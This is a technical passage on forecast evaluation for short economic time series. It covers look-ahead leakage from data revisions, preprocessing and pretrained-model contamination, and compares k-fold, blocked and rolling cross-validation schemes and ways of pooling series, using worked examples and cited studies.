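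A careful split of the sample does not solve this. Clark selected a model of American inflation on data from 1965 to 1989 and tested it on the 40 quarters from 1990 to 1999. The selected model included energy prices, import prices and the use of industrial capacity, and these variables improved the forecasts according to all four tests. The search did not use the test period, but Clark chose the candidate variables in 2000, after economists had seen the inflation of the 1990s, and earlier research may have favoured variables that did well in those years. Clark makes the general point that a search by the whole profession can shape the list of candidates.

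Li mentions a remedy from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that lets an analyst consult the same test data repeatedly. A program adds carefully chosen noise to each answer, so the analyst learns little about individual test outcomes. Scores based on 40 quarterly errors are already so noisy that the extra noise would probably make them uninformative.

Only new data give complete protection. A forecaster who records each one-quarter-ahead forecast before the outcome is known gains four errors a year that played no part in tuning. Collecting 40, the number of folds in the running example, would take ten years, but even a few can be enough to show that a tuned model's reported accuracy was far too high.

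## Information from the future that enters the folds

Leakage occurs when a fold uses information that was not available at its forecast origin. Unlike a forecast recorded in advance, a reconstructed forecast can depend on later outcomes, even if the analyst has tuned nothing. Analysts can check for leakage by asking whether someone could have made the forecast on the origin date.

Changing the data after the origin and rerunning the whole procedure, as described in the previous section, shows whether the analyst's own calculations use future information. This check misses two other leaks. The statistical office may have later revised the figures from before the origin, and a pretrained model may have been trained on data from after it.

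### Revised figures and publication delays

The first origin in the running example is the last quarter of 2015, but output figures for that quarter would typically appear only around the end of January 2016. On 31 December 2015, a forecaster would have had data only up to the third quarter. If the series is a random walk with shocks of variance 1, a forecast for the first quarter of 2016 misses two shocks instead of one, so its expected squared error is 2 instead of 1. At a horizon of four quarters, the error is 5 instead of 4. The analyst can either date each forecast by when the last figure came out or lengthen the horizon by a quarter.

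Delays also differ between predictors, so the latest months are missing for some series but not others. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) forecast 123 monthly American series, carrying the last value forward if a series was two months late and excluding series with longer delays. Future information can also leak into a forecast within a single day. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a forecast that uses statistics for the whole day and so can't be run until midnight, although its users finish work at 5 p.m.

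Revisions are harder to deal with because they change values that were already published. A data vintage is a series as it stood on a given date. Each new vintage of quarterly output adds a quarter and may alter many earlier ones, so the vintages together form what Clark and McCracken call a triangular array. According to work by Dean Croushore that Carriero and colleagues cite, the average absolute revision to GDP growth exceeds one percentage point at an annual rate. This is large compared with ordinary forecast errors. In *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), for example, a simple running mean of past American growth had a root mean squared error of 1.27 points for 2012–2024, excluding 2020 and 2021.

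Revised data can change which forecast ranks first. Suppose growth, measured from its mean, equals half the previous quarter's growth plus a shock of variance 1. The first release equals the final figure plus independent noise of variance 0.5. A rival forecast uses an unrevised business survey and has an expected squared error of 1.05.

1. On today's data, the autoregression uses the final figure for the previous quarter. Its expected squared error is 1.00, so it beats the survey.
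2. In real time, it has to apply the coefficient of 0.5 to a first release. The noise adds 0.5² × 0.5, which raises the expected squared error to 1.125, so the survey wins.
3. If the analyst estimates the coefficient from first releases, it falls to 0.36, because a noisy figure deserves less weight. The expected squared error is then 1.09, still worse than the survey.

The third step needs more than one vintage. In a single vintage, most figures have already been revised and only the last few are preliminary, so a regression on it gives a coefficient close to 0.5. To get 0.36, the analyst has to pair each outcome with the figure first published for the previous quarter.

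Carriero and colleagues cite Ghysels and co-authors, who found that macroeconomic variables predict bond returns much less well with real-time data than with revised data.

### Which release to forecast

The analyst also has to choose which version of the outcome to score against. It is better to use figures of the same age for every fold than to use today's series, where the figures differ in age. In the running example, the figure for the first target, the last quarter of 2016, has had nine years of revisions, while the figure for the last quarter of 2025 is nearly new. Arunkumar and colleagues score against the first release. Carriero and colleagues use the figure available about six months after the target date, to avoid the noise of preliminary releases without counting later revisions as forecast errors.

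A trader who cares about the number on publication day needs the first release, while a later release is better for judging the state of the economy. The choice can greatly affect the reported accuracy. If revisions are unpredictable and normally distributed, with an average size of one point, a forecast with a root mean squared error of 1.27 against the first release has an error of about 1.8 against the final figure. The choice has less effect on the comparison between two forecasts, because an unpredictable revision adds the same amount to the expected squared error of both.

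For American data, the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED archive and the Philadelphia Fed's Real-Time Data Set store old vintages of the data. At each origin, the analyst loads the vintage of that date and runs the whole procedure on it, so the 37 folds need 37 vintages. If no archive exists, the analyst can still account for publication delays and check whether the ranking stays the same without the heavily revised predictors. A company's own sales figures may need little or no revision, in which case today's data are good enough.

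### Preprocessing the whole series

Analysts often clean or transform a series before dividing it into folds. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing, decomposing or normalising the whole series first, because each step can let later values affect the data in earlier folds.

Suppose the 80 quarters are independent draws with mean zero and variance 1, so that no forecast using only past values can have an expected squared error below 1. An analyst smooths the series by replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, then uses the smoothed value at the origin as the forecast for the next quarter. If quarters 39, 40 and 41 are 0.2, −0.5 and 1.5, the smoothed value at quarter 40 is 0.4. Its squared error as a forecast for quarter 41 is 1.21, compared with 2.25 for a forecast of zero, but the 0.4 includes a third of the outcome it is meant to predict. In general,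 the error is two thirds of the outcome minus a third of each of the two earlier values. Its variance is therefore 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9, or 0.67, so a forecast with no skill appears to reduce the expected squared error by a third.

With data only up to quarter 40, the latest smoothed value is the one for quarter 39, which averages quarters 38 to 40. Its expected squared error as a forecast is 1.33. The same comparison for other steps, at a horizon of one quarter, gives:

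| Step | Using all 80 quarters | Using only the window of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with the mean | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Forecast with the mean for that quarter of the year | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Pick the best of 50 useless predictors by correlation | about 0.96 | about 1.16 |
| Forecast with the smoothed value | 0.67 | 1.33 |

In every row, the full-sample version looks better than a forecaster who knew the true process. The third row shows the problem from Clark's simulations, where each coefficient is estimated from its own window but the predictor is chosen using the test outcomes.

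Standardising with the full-sample mean and standard deviation doesn't change the forecasts from a least-squares regression with an intercept, because the coefficients adjust. It can change the forecasts from penalised regressions and neural networks. The leak is also larger if the level of the series has shifted. Suppose the mean is 0 for the first 40 quarters and 1 for the last 40, so the full-sample mean is 0.5. When forecasting the last 40 quarters from the first origin, a forecast that reverts to the full-sample mean has a squared bias of 0.25, while a forecast of 0, the mean of the data available at that origin, has a squared bias of 1.

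Extracting common factors from many predictors can leak future information in two ways. Principal components are weighted sums of the predictors at each date, so later data affect only the weights, which probably matters little if the weights are stable. Some factor models also smooth the factor itself with a two-sided filter, so its value at quarter 40 depends directly on data from quarter 41. Two-sided trend filters, such as the Hodrick–Prescott filter, have the same problem, as do most official seasonal adjustments, which is one reason adjusted figures are revised.

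The remedy is to repeat every step inside each fold. The analyst can use a two-sided filter if it is run on quarters 1–40 alone, although its last values will be less reliable than those in the middle. Carriero and colleagues, for example, smooth their factors in both directions but only within each vintage. For officially adjusted data, the analyst can use old vintages or adjust the raw figures separately in each window.

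Some full-sample choices are hard to avoid. Carriero and colleagues disclose that their list of which series to difference or put in logarithms came from a study based on the full revised sample. Such broad choices probably leak little information about the future, but an analyst should report them. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that outsiders can seldom verify a rolling evaluation.

### Models trained before the evaluation began

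Time-series foundation models are pretrained on large collections of series and can forecast a new one without further fitting. Language models are pretrained mainly on text, which may include news reports of the outcomes. For both, the estimation window only controls the model's input. The weights are the same in every fold, so shortening or moving the window cannot remove what the model learned from data after the forecast origin.

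Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct leakage, where the test series was in the training data, from indirect leakage, where the training data contained related series from the same period. They traced 401 datasets through 22 published models and found that only 6 percent of the datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models.

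To measure indirect leakage, Meyer and colleagues trained a small model on 484 series and had it forecast the S&P 500 during the crash of early 2020. The training data excluded the S&P 500 but included seven other stock indices. One version of the model saw these indices up to December 2019, and the other saw them up to December 2020. Up to the start of May, the second version's mean absolute error was about 12 percent lower. After that, the two were equally accurate. They also describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid, where almost all the training series moved closely with the target. Extending those series into the test period reduced the error by 43 percent.

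A company that forecasts its own unpublished sales avoids direct leakage but can still have indirect leakage. If the model was trained on other firms' sales through 2020, its training data includes the pandemic's effects on those sales.

Pretraining on a series does not always make a model much better at forecasting it. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) compared forecasts from Chronos, a family of models, for American rain gauges in its training data and nearby gauges outside it, over the same years. The forecasts were no more accurate for the gauges in the training data. Allowing for sampling error, the advantage from training on them was at most 5 to 6 percent of the loss, although the study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5 percent or more.

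Yang and colleagues then added copies of other rainfall records to the training data. One Chronos model forecast a record noticeably better only after about 20 exposures to it, whereas its original training had covered each day about once. Other models needed between 8 and 80 exposures, and one showed no effect after 320. American GDP appears in far more datasets and texts than any rain gauge's record, so the small effect for rainfall is only weak evidence that the effect is also small for economic series.

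### Language models and past outcomes

The evidence of memorisation is strongest for language models. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o to predict whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5 percent and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0 percent for quarters after it. For quarters after its real training cutoff, in October 2023, it was right 40 percent of the time. The 40 percent figure rests on few quarters, but the similar accuracy before and after 2010 shows that the instruction did not work.

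Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that better instructions cannot solve this. A correct answer about a past quarter could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be imitated ignorance. Removing names and dates from the input is also unreliable, because GPT-4o could often identify a company from an anonymised earnings call. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that language models also mix first releases with later revisions when they recall economic data, so revised figures can still enter the folds through the model's memory.

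Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found in *ChatMacro* that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts matched standard benchmarks when prompts simulated past dates, but its real-time forecasts were "largely inaccurate and stale".

However, memory of past outcomes does not always measurably improve accuracy. Arunkumar and colleagues gave language models only the date of a quarter and asked whether American growth had been above 2 percent. The score was how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing would give 0.5. Models trained only on earlier text scored up to 0.64, because some periods had more strong quarters than others. Seven ordinary models, all released in 2024, scored 0.66 to 0.83, and six of them did significantly better than a reference model that could not have been trained on the outcomes.

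They then used the models to read Federal Reserve documents and added these readings to a real-time estimate of current-quarter GDP growth. The evaluation used old data vintages and covered 150 monthly origins in 50 quarters. With readings from models that might know the outcomes, the root mean squared error ranged from 0.9 percent higher to 3.4 percent lower than with the reference model. The test could reliably detect only reductions of at least 8.8 to 13.1 percent. Leaving out 2021 turned every gain into a loss, and leaving out 2020 removed every loss. With 40 quarters, an analyst cannot conclude from similar scores that a model is free of contamination.

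### Testing on outcomes after the training cutoff

An outcome that occurred after the model's training data ended cannot have influenced its weights. Meyer and colleagues therefore recommend test periods that begin after the latest cutoff of any model in the comparison. For horizons longer than one period, the forecast origin also has to come after the cutoff. Otherwise the model may know about quarters between the origin and the target. In the running example, this leaves very few folds:

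| Training data end in | Clean folds, h = 1 | Clean folds, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 12 of 40 | 9 of 37 |
| December 2023 | 8 of 40 | 5 of 37 |
| December 2024 | 4 of 40 | 1 of 37 |

With four independent squared errors, the standard error of their average is 71 percent of the true mean squared error. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a small sample of this kind cannot distinguish skill from undetected memorisation, so adding a few clean quarters to a long contaminated test does not validate it. Comparing scores before and after the cutoff does not solve this either, because the periods may differ in difficulty. In Yang and colleagues' data, rainfall was easier to forecast after the model's release than before it, and the difference was about twice the effect they were trying to measure.

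The stated cutoff may also be wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training data of one open model, OLMo-2, and found that its Federal Reserve documents stopped a year before the stated cutoff. That error was harmless, but when the cutoff is uncertain, the model's release date is a safer starting point for the evaluation. An agent that can search the web needs a stricter rule, because it can look up any published figure.

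*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to 16 American indicators. Four language-model agents with web search estimated each figure every hour until its official release. Over six months, the best agent was about as accurate as the consensus of professional forecasters, on a score that weights each indicator by its effect on share prices. When Zhao and colleagues let an agent continue estimating after a release, its estimates jumped to the published figure. The researchers acknowledge that the number of releases is small. Hourly estimates do not solve this, because all 1,423 of one agent's simulated bets on GDP in one test window depended on a single published number.

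Another approach is to use models whose training data ends at a known date. *DatedGPT* (2026) provides twelve language models, each trained from scratch on text up to a different year. Arunkumar and colleagues note that the cutoffs run from 2013 to 2024, so every origin in the running example has a model that could have existed at the time. But these models are much smaller than the ones a forecaster would use today, so their scores may understate the deployed model's accuracy, much like scores from a short estimation window.

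Carriero and colleagues avoid the problem for numerical data by training their model only on simulated series. At each origin, they fine-tune it on further series simulated from models estimated on that month's vintage, which takes about nine minutes. In tests from 1999 to 2024, the model's median root mean squared error one month ahead was 2.9 percent lower than that of a simple autoregression. The reduction for Chronos-2, a much larger model that may have seen the outcomes, was 2.3 percent. Chronos-2 did better three and six months ahead for 18 headline indicators, but it is unclear from this comparison whether that was due to skill or leakage.

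An ordinary pretrained model's scores on old quarters are best treated as optimistic. The analyst can start recording the model's forecasts now, along with its exact version. Switching to a newer model means starting the record again, because the newer model's training data may include quarters that the old model's did not.

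## Folds that train on later data or on other series

K-fold cross-validation splits the series into k parts, called folds, and predicts each fold from all the others, so it uses information from after the quarters it tests. But it tests every quarter and still fits each model to most of the series. Whether the resulting score is too low depends on the model and on how the analyst forms the folds.

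### What k-fold gains on 80 quarters

Five-fold cross-validation on 80 quarters fits each model to 64 quarters and tests all 80, while a rolling window of 40 quarters tests only the remaining 40. If the errors are normal and independent, doubling the number of test quarters lowers the standard error of the average squared error from 22 to 16 percent of the mean. Li's inequality shows that no design that trains only on the past can combine 64-quarter fits with tests on all 80 quarters.

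The bias from short training sets also shrinks. In the earlier regression example, the eight-predictor model has an expected loss of 1.13 when fitted to 40 quarters, 1.03 with 64 and 1.00 with all 80. With five folds, each fit uses 64 quarters, and the eight-predictor model correctly ranks ahead of the two-predictor model, but only by 0.002. With ten folds, each fit uses 72 quarters and the gap widens to 0.015.

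### Why it can work for an autoregression

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) argued in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that ordinary k-fold is legitimate when the series is stationary, the model predicts it only from its own past values, and the model's errors are uncorrelated. The errors will be roughly uncorrelated if the model includes the true process as a special case or approximates it well.

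To apply k-fold to an autoregression, the analyst first turns the series into rows, each with a target and the values that precede it. With two lags, some of the rows are:

| Row | Predictors | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | quarters 47 and 48 | quarter 49 |
| 50 | quarters 48 and 49 | quarter 50 |
| 51 | quarters 49 and 50 | quarter 51 |
| 52 | quarters 50 and 51 | quarter 52 |

Suppose row 50 is in the test fold and the other three are in the training data. The value of quarter 50 is then still in the training data, as a predictor in rows 51 and 52. This looks like leakage, but it does little harm:

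1. The target in row 50 is the part that quarters 48 and 49 explain, plus a shock. To beat a real forecast, the model would need information about that shock.
2. Rows 51 and 52 affect the fitted coefficients only through the relation between each quarter and the two before it.
3. The shocks in quarters 51 and 52 are uncorrelated with the shock in quarter 50. The coefficient errors that they cause therefore do not, to a first approximation, move the prediction for row 50 towards its target.

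Filling in a missing row in the middle of the series is then about as hard as forecasting the next one.

The approximation matters in a small sample. Write the held-out value as μ + ε, where μ is the part the past explains and ε is the shock, and let m be the prediction from the other rows. The squared error is

(μ + ε − m)² = ε² + (μ − m)² + 2με − 2mε.

The first two terms are the unavoidable noise and the model's error, which add up to the loss the analyst wants to estimate. The third averages zero, so the score is unbiased only if the product mε averages zero too. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, showed that it generally does not, even if the shocks are unpredictable. The shock in quarter 50 also changes later quarters, which are predictors in later training rows, so it influences the coefficients that predict quarter 50. The bias can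 differ between models and so affect their ranking.

The bias vanishes in large samples and is probably small for most series of 80 quarters. For least squares, the 1/n term of the bias is exactly zero, because each later shock averages zero whatever came before it, and the remainder shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². The bias could still matter for very persistent series, whose shocks affect many later rows. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues, in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, also say that the existing support for cross-validation on dependent data comes from large-sample results.

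### When the conditions fail

When the predictors include something other than past values, such as the date, a k-fold score can measure how well a model fills gaps instead of how well it forecasts. Suppose a stationary series has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring quarters and shocks of variance 1. No forecast one quarter ahead can have an expected squared error below 1. But a random forest with the date as a predictor can estimate a held-out quarter from the quarters on either side, and the average of those two values has an expected squared error of only 0.55.

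Lusompa shows that outside predictors do not cause this bias if the model's errors are unpredictable and unrelated to the predictors at every date, past and future, but considers these conditions unrealistic for most time series. Interest rates, for example, respond to earlier surprises in inflation.

K-fold cannot be used with some models. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks process a series in order, carrying information from each period to the next. Removing random quarters from the middle interrupts this process, so these models need rolling evaluation.

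**Correlated errors.** Errors are correlated if the model omits a useful lag or if the horizon is longer than one period. Suppose quarterly growth is independent across quarters, and the analyst forecasts four-quarter growth with its historical mean. The 80 quarters contain 77 overlapping four-quarter growth rates, and neighbouring rates share three quarters. If the analyst leaves out one rate at a time, the rates that overlap with it stay in the training data and pull the mean towards it. Relative to the variance of four-quarter growth, the expected score is 0.97 and the true expected loss is 1.05, so the score is 7 percent too low. Each further coefficient on a persistent predictor can add a bias of similar size.

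Rob Hyndman wrote in *cross validation for time series* (R-bloggers, 2016) that cross-validation can be applied to any model whose predictors are lagged values of the target. This claim is too broad for direct forecasts several quarters ahead, because their errors overlap even if the model is correct. K-fold can be used to score the one-quarter model behind an iterated forecast, but the score covers only the one-quarter step.

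Hewamalage and colleagues recommend applying the Ljung-Box test to the held-out errors to check for correlation. It tests whether the errors' autocorrelations over a range of lags are jointly larger than chance would produce. Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar {forecast}* documents an R function that runs k-fold cross-validation on autoregressions and applies this test with 24 lags by default. According to a copy of the function's help page, Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, a significant result means the scores may be too low and the analyst should not use them.

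With 80 quarters of data, a result that is not significant is weak evidence that the errors are uncorrelated. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.2, the test with 24 lags will detect it only about one time in eight. A test of the first lag alone will detect it about 45 percent of the time.

The series from the previous section has a mean of 0 for the first 40 quarters and 1 for the last 40. If we forecast it with the mean of the training data, shuffled k-fold gives a mean of about 0.5 in every fit, and so a squared bias of 0.25. An expanding window that starts at quarter 40 has an average squared bias of 0.51, because its first forecasts are made before the shift has affected the estimate.

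The deployed model, fitted to all 80 quarters, also forecasts 0.5. Its squared bias is 0.25, as k-fold indicates, if the mean stays at 1, but 2.25 if the mean rises by 1 again. K-fold measures a model's error when its training data already include the changes in the series. Rolling evaluation also measures the error when a change is not yet in the training data, but only for changes that occurred during the test period.

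### Contiguous blocks and gaps

Blocked cross-validation can reduce leakage by keeping neighbouring quarters in the same fold. Each fold is a contiguous stretch, so with 80 quarters and five folds, the first fold is quarters 1–16. Only quarters near the edge of a block then have close neighbours in the training data. In the example with four-quarter growth, using five blocks raises the expected score from 0.97 to about 1.05, almost exactly the true loss.

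Hv-block cross-validation, which Jeffrey Racine proposed in 2000, also leaves the quarters next to each test block out of the training data. Here h is the width of this gap, not the forecast horizon. Modified cross-validation keeps the shuffled folds and removes every training quarter that lies too close to any test quarter.

For one-quarter forecasts with four lags, a gap of four quarters on each side ensures that no training row shares a value with a test row. Direct forecasts four quarters ahead need a gap of seven. The number of quarters left for each fit, before the loss of the first few to lags, is:

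| Scheme | No gap | Gap of 4 | Gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 contiguous blocks | 64 | 56 to 60 | 50 to 57 |
| 10 contiguous blocks | 72 | 64 to 68 | 58 to 65 |
| 5 shuffled folds | 64 | about 10 | about 3 |
| 10 shuffled folds | 72 | about 30 | about 16 |

The higher figures for contiguous blocks apply to the first and last blocks, which need a gap on only one side. Shuffled folds scatter the test quarters over the whole series, so the gaps around them remove most of the training data. Modified cross-validation is therefore impractical on 80 quarters unless the gap is very narrow.

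Gaps around contiguous blocks are practical, but they can cancel the advantage of k-fold. In the regression example, the eight-predictor model overtakes the two-predictor model at 63 observations. Five blocks rank the two models correctly without gaps but wrongly with gaps of four. Ten blocks rank them correctly even with gaps of four.

Li suggests removing as many periods as the horizon before each test block, and the horizon plus an extra margin after it. The total removed around all the blocks should be a small fraction of the series. With five blocks, a horizon of four quarters and a margin of four, the total is 60 quarters, so by this standard a series of 80 quarters is too short for four-quarter forecasts with full gaps.

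### Spurious skill in pure noise

Li also shows why the position of the later data matters more than the amount. Suppose that no loss exceeds M in absolute value. Replacing the later training data with data independent of everything up to the test point would then change the expected loss by at most

2Mβ(δ),

where δ is the distance from the test point to the nearest later training point. The mixing coefficient β(δ) measures how far the past and the future beyond that distance are from being independent, and it is zero if they are independent. The amount of later data does not appear in the bound. Li treats the result of Bergmeir and colleagues as a special case, in which the data are dependent but the model cannot exploit the dependence.

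In a simulation, Li generated 3,000 independent random returns and had a model predict the sum of the next 20. Its predictors were four moving averages of past returns. The model found the training period whose moving averages were most similar to the current ones and used that period's outcome as its prediction. No method can predict such returns with any real skill, so the true correlation between predictions and outcomes is zero.

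| Scheme | Reported correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous 5-fold | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous 5-fold with gaps of 20 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Expanding window with gaps of 20 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Last 20 percent held out, with a gap of 20 | 0.044 | 0.028 |

Moving averages change slowly, so when periods are shuffled into folds, the training period most similar to a test period is usually one of its neighbours. The two periods' outcomes share most of their 20 returns. When Li removed all training data within a given distance of each test point, the spurious correlation fell from 0.34 with no gap to 0.13 with a gap of two periods and 0.01 with a gap of ten.

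Both 5-fold schemes trained on the same amount of later data, and only the shuffled one showed skill that did not exist. But the good result for contiguous folds depends partly on the length of the series. In Li's simulation, only about 5 percent of the test periods were so near the edge of a block that their outcome overlapped with one in the training data. With 80 quarters, five blocks and a horizon of four, about 30 percent would be.

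Leakage also affected this model unusually strongly, because each prediction copies a single training outcome. A regression spreads the influence of each row over the whole fit, so leakage biases its evaluation less, as in the 7 percent bias for the historical mean. Nearest-neighbour methods and deep decision trees are closer to Li's case, so shuffled folds are unsafe for them whenever outcomes overlap.

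### Whether to keep the time order on a short series

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend rolling evaluation for long series and k-fold for short ones, provided that the analyst deals with non-stationarity and checks the errors for autocorrelation. They recommend k-fold for short series because the first rolling folds would have too little training data. They add that differencing a trending series, or removing a predictable trend or seasonal pattern, may make it stationary enough for k-fold.

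Bergmeir and colleagues tested their argument on simulated stationary series of 200 values. K-fold cross-validation estimated the error of correctly specified models more accurately than an out-of-sample test did. In a 2019 study of error estimates, Cerqueira and colleagues objected that that out-of-sample test used only one split of the data. Real series are also less likely to be stationary than simulated ones.

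Their study gives some support to both sides. They split 62 real series into 31 that passed a stationarity test and 31 that failed it. On the series that passed, ordinary k-fold estimated the true later error most closely on average. On the series that failed, k-fold was among the worst methods, and the best were a single holdout at the end and a repeated holdout, which picks random dates, trains on the stretch before each date and tests on the stretch after it.

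In the version published in 2020, Cerqueira and colleagues increased the number of real series to 174. They concluded that blocked cross-validation can be used on stationary series and that repeated holdout is the most accurate method on non-stationary series.

Hewamalage and colleagues criticise the study for using machine-learning models that do not handle non-stationarity, since k-fold might have looked better with models that do. The criticism may be partly unfair, because the 2019 version reports differencing the series that needed it to remove a trend. The main results came from a rule-based regression method, and a penalised regression and a random forest led to similar conclusions. These models were reasonable at the time, but the study does not show how the schemes compare for more recent ones.

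Cerqueira and colleagues varied the length of simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values and found no noticeable effect on the accuracy of the error estimates, so their study also gives no direct evidence that k-fold is especially good on short series.

An analyst with 80 quarters can seldom be sure that the series is stationary, because tests for stationarity have little power at that length. Twenty years of economic data are also likely to include at least one break. Rolling evaluation therefore seems the safer choice for reporting how accurate a model's forecasts will be. Blocked k-fold is a useful additional check when choosing between autoregressions that forecast one quarter ahead, since it tests twice as many quarters and uses longer training sets.

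### Choosing a model instead of estimating its error

An evaluation scheme can misjudge every model's error and still rank the models correctly. For example, if k-fold cross-validation makes all error estimates 10 percent too low, the best model still comes first. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) therefore tests how well ten schemes choose a model.

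The study tested 50 versions of machine-learning methods, such as random forests, support vector machines and small neural networks, on 3,111 real series, most of them daily. It used each scheme to choose a model on the first 70 percent of a series, then used the remaining 30 percent to determine which model was actually best.

The schemes picked the best of the 50 models only 7 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a random choice. Their picks were usually almost as accurate, though, as the median increase in root mean squared error over the best model was between 0.28 and 0.58 percent. Breaking the time order did little harm here. Shuffled k-fold came within 0.04 percentage points of the best schemes.

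Choosing the wrong model increases the error more on the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations. The next table gives the median percentage increase for seven of the schemes on these series. In the first column, the analyst chooses the model with the lowest average error over the folds. In the second, the analyst ranks the models in each fold and chooses the one with the best average rank, which limits the influence of a single bad fold.

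| Scheme | Lowest average error | Best average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Hv-block | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| Shuffled k-fold | 1.30 | 1.21 |
| Blocked k-fold | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Expanding window, early folds dropped | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| Expanding window | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Sliding window | 1.70 | 1.76 |
| Single holdout | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Two of the k-fold schemes rank highest, but their lead over the expanding window is small compared with the variation between series. For each scheme, the results for the middle half of the series span more than two percentage points. The clearest finding is that the single holdout did worst.

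Ignoring the first 40 percent of the expanding window's folds, which have the least training data, helped on the shorter series with average ranks (from 1.44 to 1.30) but made no difference with average errors. Over all 3,111 series, it made the choice slightly worse with either method. In the running example, the first fold already has 40 quarters, half of the series, so starting there excludes most of the weak folds.

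"Short" in this study means fewer than 1,000 observations, and most of the series had at least 500. With 80 quarters, all the schemes would probably do worse, and their ranking could change. The sliding-window result is also weak evidence about a rolling window of 40 quarters, because the sliding window held only one tenth of the data, which would be eight quarters in the running example.

### Pooling many series

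A company may have 80 quarters of sales for each of 200 products, and a statistical office may have hundreds of regional series. The analyst can then pool the forecast errors from all the series, after dividing each error by the typical size of changes in its series so that large series do not dominate. The analyst can also fit one global model to all the series, which provides thousands of rows to train on even if each series is short.

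Pooling several series adds a choice about how to split the data. Time-wise validation trains on the early part of every series and tests on the later part of the same series. Series-wise validation trains on the early part of some series and tests on the later part of others. Both keep the time order, but only series-wise validation tests whether the model works on a series it was not fitted to.

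Cerqueira and colleagues compared the two approaches for global models, using ten neural network designs and 11 datasets with 5,776 series in total. The datasets included quarterly series from the M1 and M3 forecasting competitions, and these series average only about 49 observations each. For every dataset, they used one time-wise scheme and six series-wise ones to choose a network, then refitted it and measured its error on the last part of each series.

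In the main experiment, they withheld 30 percent of the series until this final test, to imitate new products or customers that appear after the model is built. In a second experiment, every series was available from the start. The table shows average results, with errors measured as MASE, a scaled absolute error. For the six series-wise schemes, it gives the range.

| | Time-wise | Series-wise |
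|---|---|---|
| New series appear: error of the chosen model | 0.883 | 0.857 to 0.877 |
| New series appear: gap between estimated and true error | 0.109 | 0.120 to 0.141 |
| No new series: error of the chosen model | 0.849 | 0.859 to 0.871 |
| No new series: gap between estimated and true error | 0.092 | 0.105 to 14.3 |

Series-wise validation selected better models when new series appeared, and time-wise validation selected better ones when they did not. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute this to each scheme favoring models that do well at the kind of forecasting it tests. A network may forecast well because it has learned patterns particular to the series in its training data, which helps while those series continue but not with a new one.

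Time-wise validation gave the more accurate error estimates in both experiments. The figure of 14.3 comes from one scheme based on repeated resampling, and the other five schemes were at or below 0.127. However, when new series appeared, time-wise validation underestimated the true error in 32 percent of cases, compared with about 26 percent for four of the series-wise schemes.

The advantage of series-wise validation in choosing models depends heavily on one dataset of 21 weather series, which accounts for about two thirds of the difference between time-wise validation and the best series-wise scheme. Without that dataset, the two averages are 0.859 and 0.850, and one of the other series-wise schemes does worse than time-wise validation. The reversal between the two experiments makes sense, but its size is uncertain because there are only 11 datasets.

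The choice between the schemes therefore depends on how the company will use the model. A retailer that will forecast the same 200 products next year should split by time. If a third of its products will be new, it should also test the model on products left out of the fitting.

### Why series hit by the same recession are not independent

Pooling 200 series provides less than 200 times the evidence of one series, because a recession affects most of them at once. Suppose an analyst has forecasts for 100 firms over 40 quarters. Each firm's forecast error is the sum of a shock common to all firms and a shock specific to that firm. Both shocks are normal with variance 1 and independent over time, so the expected squared error is 2.

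In any quarter, two firms' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and their squared errors a correlation of 0.25. By the same reasoning as for the effective number of folds, the 100 firms provide about as much evidence as 3.9 independent ones. Adding more firms could not raise that number above 4.

The analyst cannot detect the problem by comparing the folds. If the analyst divides the firms into five groups of 20 and computes the average loss for each, the five averages will be close together, because all the groups experienced the same common shocks. The standard error calculated from their spread is about 0.04, or 2 percent of the overall average, but the true standard error is 0.23, or 11 percent.

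Forecasts also look too accurate if the analyst splits by firm and ignores the dates. Suppose the model trains on 80 firms through the whole period, with the date as a predictor, and then predicts the other 20 firms in the same quarters. It can learn each quarter's common shock from the 80 firms, which brings its expected squared error down to about 1.01. The lowest expected squared error for a forecast made before the quarter is 2. Series-wise validation, as Cerqueira and colleagues define it, avoids this problem only if the split falls on the same calendar date for every series.

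Hewamalage and colleagues note that series in the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions do not share the same dates. One series may end before a crisis and another after it, so the training data can still include the crisis even when the last observations of each series are held out. A company's own records usually cover the same dates, but an analyst who combines data from several sources should check the dates.

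When series share shocks, the analyst should put all the series for a given date in the same fold. Repeated forecasts of one outcome should also be in the same fold. For the German growth forecasts that Krüger and Plett studied, the natural fold is at least one target year. If the forecasts reach two years ahead, errors for neighbouring years can be correlated too, and the folds need a gap between them.

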